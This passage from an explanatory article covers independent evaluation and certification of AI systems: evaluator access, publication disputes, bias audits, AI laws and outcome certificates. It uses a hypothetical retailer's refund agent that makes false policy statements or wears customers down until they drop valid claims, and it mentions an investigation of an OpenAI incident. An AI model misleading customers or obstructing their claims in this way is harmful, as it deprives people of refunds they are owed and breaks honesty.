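Six METR employees are in the third tier, with company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. SecureBio is in the first tier. So if METR and SecureBio both publish favourable reviews of Anthropic, only SecureBio needed permission to publish.

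Evaluators also get different amounts of time. A policy researcher at Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a technical report from the large developers' industry body, says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most useful, which leaves the company being assessed to decide how much assessment it needs.

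### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals.

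Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and choice of what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

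These statements leave room for disagreement, because a fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in illustrates the pressures involved. They originally had two days at OpenAI but ended up with six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted some non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company.

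They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also acknowledged that their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgements, so an evaluator can soften a report even when nobody orders it to.

OpenAI agreed terms with four assessors in November. According to Apollo Research's announcement, which thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limits, and OpenAI can't request a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

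Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview. Another assessor, Transluce, has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but Thezvi shares the article's main objection. Thezvi thinks the four assessors are good choices but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised.

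Evaluators can depend on developers without taking a fee. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page says that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR said in one report that this encourages a cordial relationship, and that some of the staff involved had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will evaluate Anthropic's models, and NPR notes that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

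METR's record suggests that such ties don't always prevent criticism. In May 2026, it publicly found that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate. Anthropic gave it more access in October, and METR reviewed two chapters of the company's next risk report that autumn. But one evaluator's experience can't show what others left out to keep their access. METR also has about $71 million in new funding commitments, so losing a developer's goodwill would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm.

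### Whether anyone corrects the faults

An honest assessment is of limited use if nobody acts on it. Tests of facial-analysis software are the clearest example of companies acting on an assessment. In 2018, researchers published error rates for products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. The products were much worse at identifying the sex of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the tests after the companies had released new versions and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

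Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the same group. This suggests that publicity helped, although the researchers did not choose the companies at random and some improvement might have happened anyway. Unlike most certificates, the results were public, specific and easy to compare.

A legal duty to publish audits may result in few being published. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and post a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may still have been complying with the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has no such tool or has chosen not to publish.

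Kim and colleagues, whose responsibility matrix the retailer adapted, also tried out the rest of Carnegie Mellon's assurance framework. An assessor interviews everyone from leaders to users, collects documents, and grades both the process and its results from "lagging" to "industry-leading". In the final report, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest is for cases where the assessor did not have enough access to judge, a good idea that other schemes could copy.

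The researchers interviewed 11 people about the two systems and asked six experts for their views. They found that the team behind the document-labelling tool had not properly consulted the intended users. One member said the team had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The company never put the tool into use. An outside assessment at the planning stage might have saved the company the expense of building it.

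This was an early test with modest aims. The researchers collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested only the process half of the framework, not the results half. They also developed the framework using the first system and then applied it to that same system. The experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, and one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. PwC, which sells assurance, paid for part of the research. Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call for long-term studies of whether organisations carry out the recommendations.

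The retailer can make correction more likely by agreeing on it in advance. Its contract with the brand could require a written response to every failed test within 30 days and a retest of each correction by the same assessor. The retest should use new cases as well as the ones that failed.

### What laws and promises require

The main AI laws do not require the retailer to have its refund agent independently assessed. The current debate is about the companies that develop the most capable models. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluation of these companies, though the EU's AI Act recommends it. Illinois's SB 315, which concerns independent audits of the largest developers, may be an exception. A retailer that hopes to rely on such an audit should check when the duty starts, what the auditor must examine and who can read the result.

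Two California bills from 2025 deal with other parts of the problem. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would give certified developers a defence against some injury claims. That would make a certificate more valuable, but also give developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by them. Bills are often heavily amended, so readers should check the current text and status of both.

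In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222, which creates a pilot programme for independent organisations that assess whether AI systems meet the state's safety and governance aims.

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Reuters notes that it does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore meet its pledge with a review at any of the institute's four assurance levels. OpenAI says that its agreements with the four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord.

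### Certifying good results

Nearly all of these assessments look for harm or check procedures. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, wants certificates to cover whether a system actually benefits people. Its argument starts with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad and so won't pay extra for a good one, which leaves honest sellers little reason to offer it. Similarly, a company that spends heavily on safety can't charge more if its claims look the same as everyone else's.

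The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Although 73% agreed that companies with better practices were likely to be more successful, only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. To address this, the council proposes a certificate with several tiers. The lowest would use evidence that many companies already have, and the higher ones would require independent evidence of good results in real use.

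For the refund agent, such evidence might be the share of customers with valid claims who received the right amount within a week, compared with the share when people handled the claims. This comparison would expose an agent that makes few false statements but exhausts customers until they give up.

Evidence of benefit would also be hard to collect. The retailer knows how many refunds it paid, but not how many customers were entitled to one and never asked. If refunds became faster after the retailer introduced the agent, a new courier might be the reason. The council replies that certifiers can begin with existing evidence and raise the standard as measurement improves, but a company in the lowest tier could then display a label for beneficial AI with no evidence of benefit.

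Some evidence suggests that weak labels make matters worse. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, by the economist Benjamin Edelman, compared websites with and without privacy seals in the 2000s. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from the seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were easy for them to meet. Sites with a seal from the stricter BBBOnline were slightly more trustworthy than average. The lesson for AI is that how strict an assessment is matters more than whether a system has a label.

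BSI cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. BSI sells such validation, and the figure does not show whether these leaders would read the scope of an assessment.

The council also has an interest, because it would gain influence, and perhaps income, if outcome certificates became common. The paper does not say whether the council plans to issue them. It acknowledges that certifiers can fall under the industry's influence, and it calls for public oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach similar results. It also presents SOC 2 as a model because buyers' demands made it almost compulsory without a law, but those demands also created the market for templated reports.

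Measuring results in use is a good idea, but the case for turning them into a label is weaker. The retailer could simply publish, "Release 12 made 61 false statements of policy in 30,000 conversations from April to June 2027, against a limit of 30. An outside firm checked the count." These results wouldn't earn a gold badge, but publishing them would help the clothing brand more than a badge would.
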